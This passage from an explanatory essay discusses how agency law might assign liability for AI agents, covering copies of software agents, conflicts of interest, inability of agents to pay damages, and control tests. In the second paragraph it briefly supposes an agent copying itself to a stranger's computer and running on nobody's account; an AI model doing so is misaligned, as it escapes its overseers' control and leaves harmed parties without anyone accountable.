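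Software can be copied, which makes it unclear how many agents someone has. If the bakery runs ten copies of its software with a weekly limit of $2,000, it may have authorised $2,000 of spending a week or $20,000. Counting agents also matters for conflicts of interest, because a human agent may not secretly represent both sides of a deal. If the bakery and the mill both use software built on the same model, that could be one agent with two principals or two separate agents. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, is about the difficulty of telling AI agents apart when assigning liability.

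Claims by outsiders can often be settled without counting the agents. A rule that a firm is responsible for everything running on its account would cover all ten copies and any update. Conflicts of interest need a more detailed rule, which should probably depend on whether the two systems share information or instructions, since two firms can use the same email program without conflict. Neither rule helps when an agent copies itself to a stranger's computer and runs on nobody's account.

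### Who can pay

An AI agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II*. This is less of a problem for vicarious liability than it seems, because employees often cannot afford to compensate the people they injure either, which is one reason victims sue employers.

When agency law would release the principal, it matters much more that an AI agent cannot be sued. A business is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, because it does not control how the contractor works. The victim can still sue the contractor, who may well have insurance. *Acting with AI* would apply the same test of control when a person and an AI system plan a task together. If the user had too little control to be liable, the victim would have to find another company to sue and prove a claim against it.

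If courts applied the test strictly, users could reduce their liability by giving agents more freedom. A legislature could prevent this by making the user liable unless the developer or another insured company had accepted liability for the agent's acts. The bakery would then pay for damage its software caused, however little control the bakery had over it, and could recover the money from the developer if their contract allowed it.
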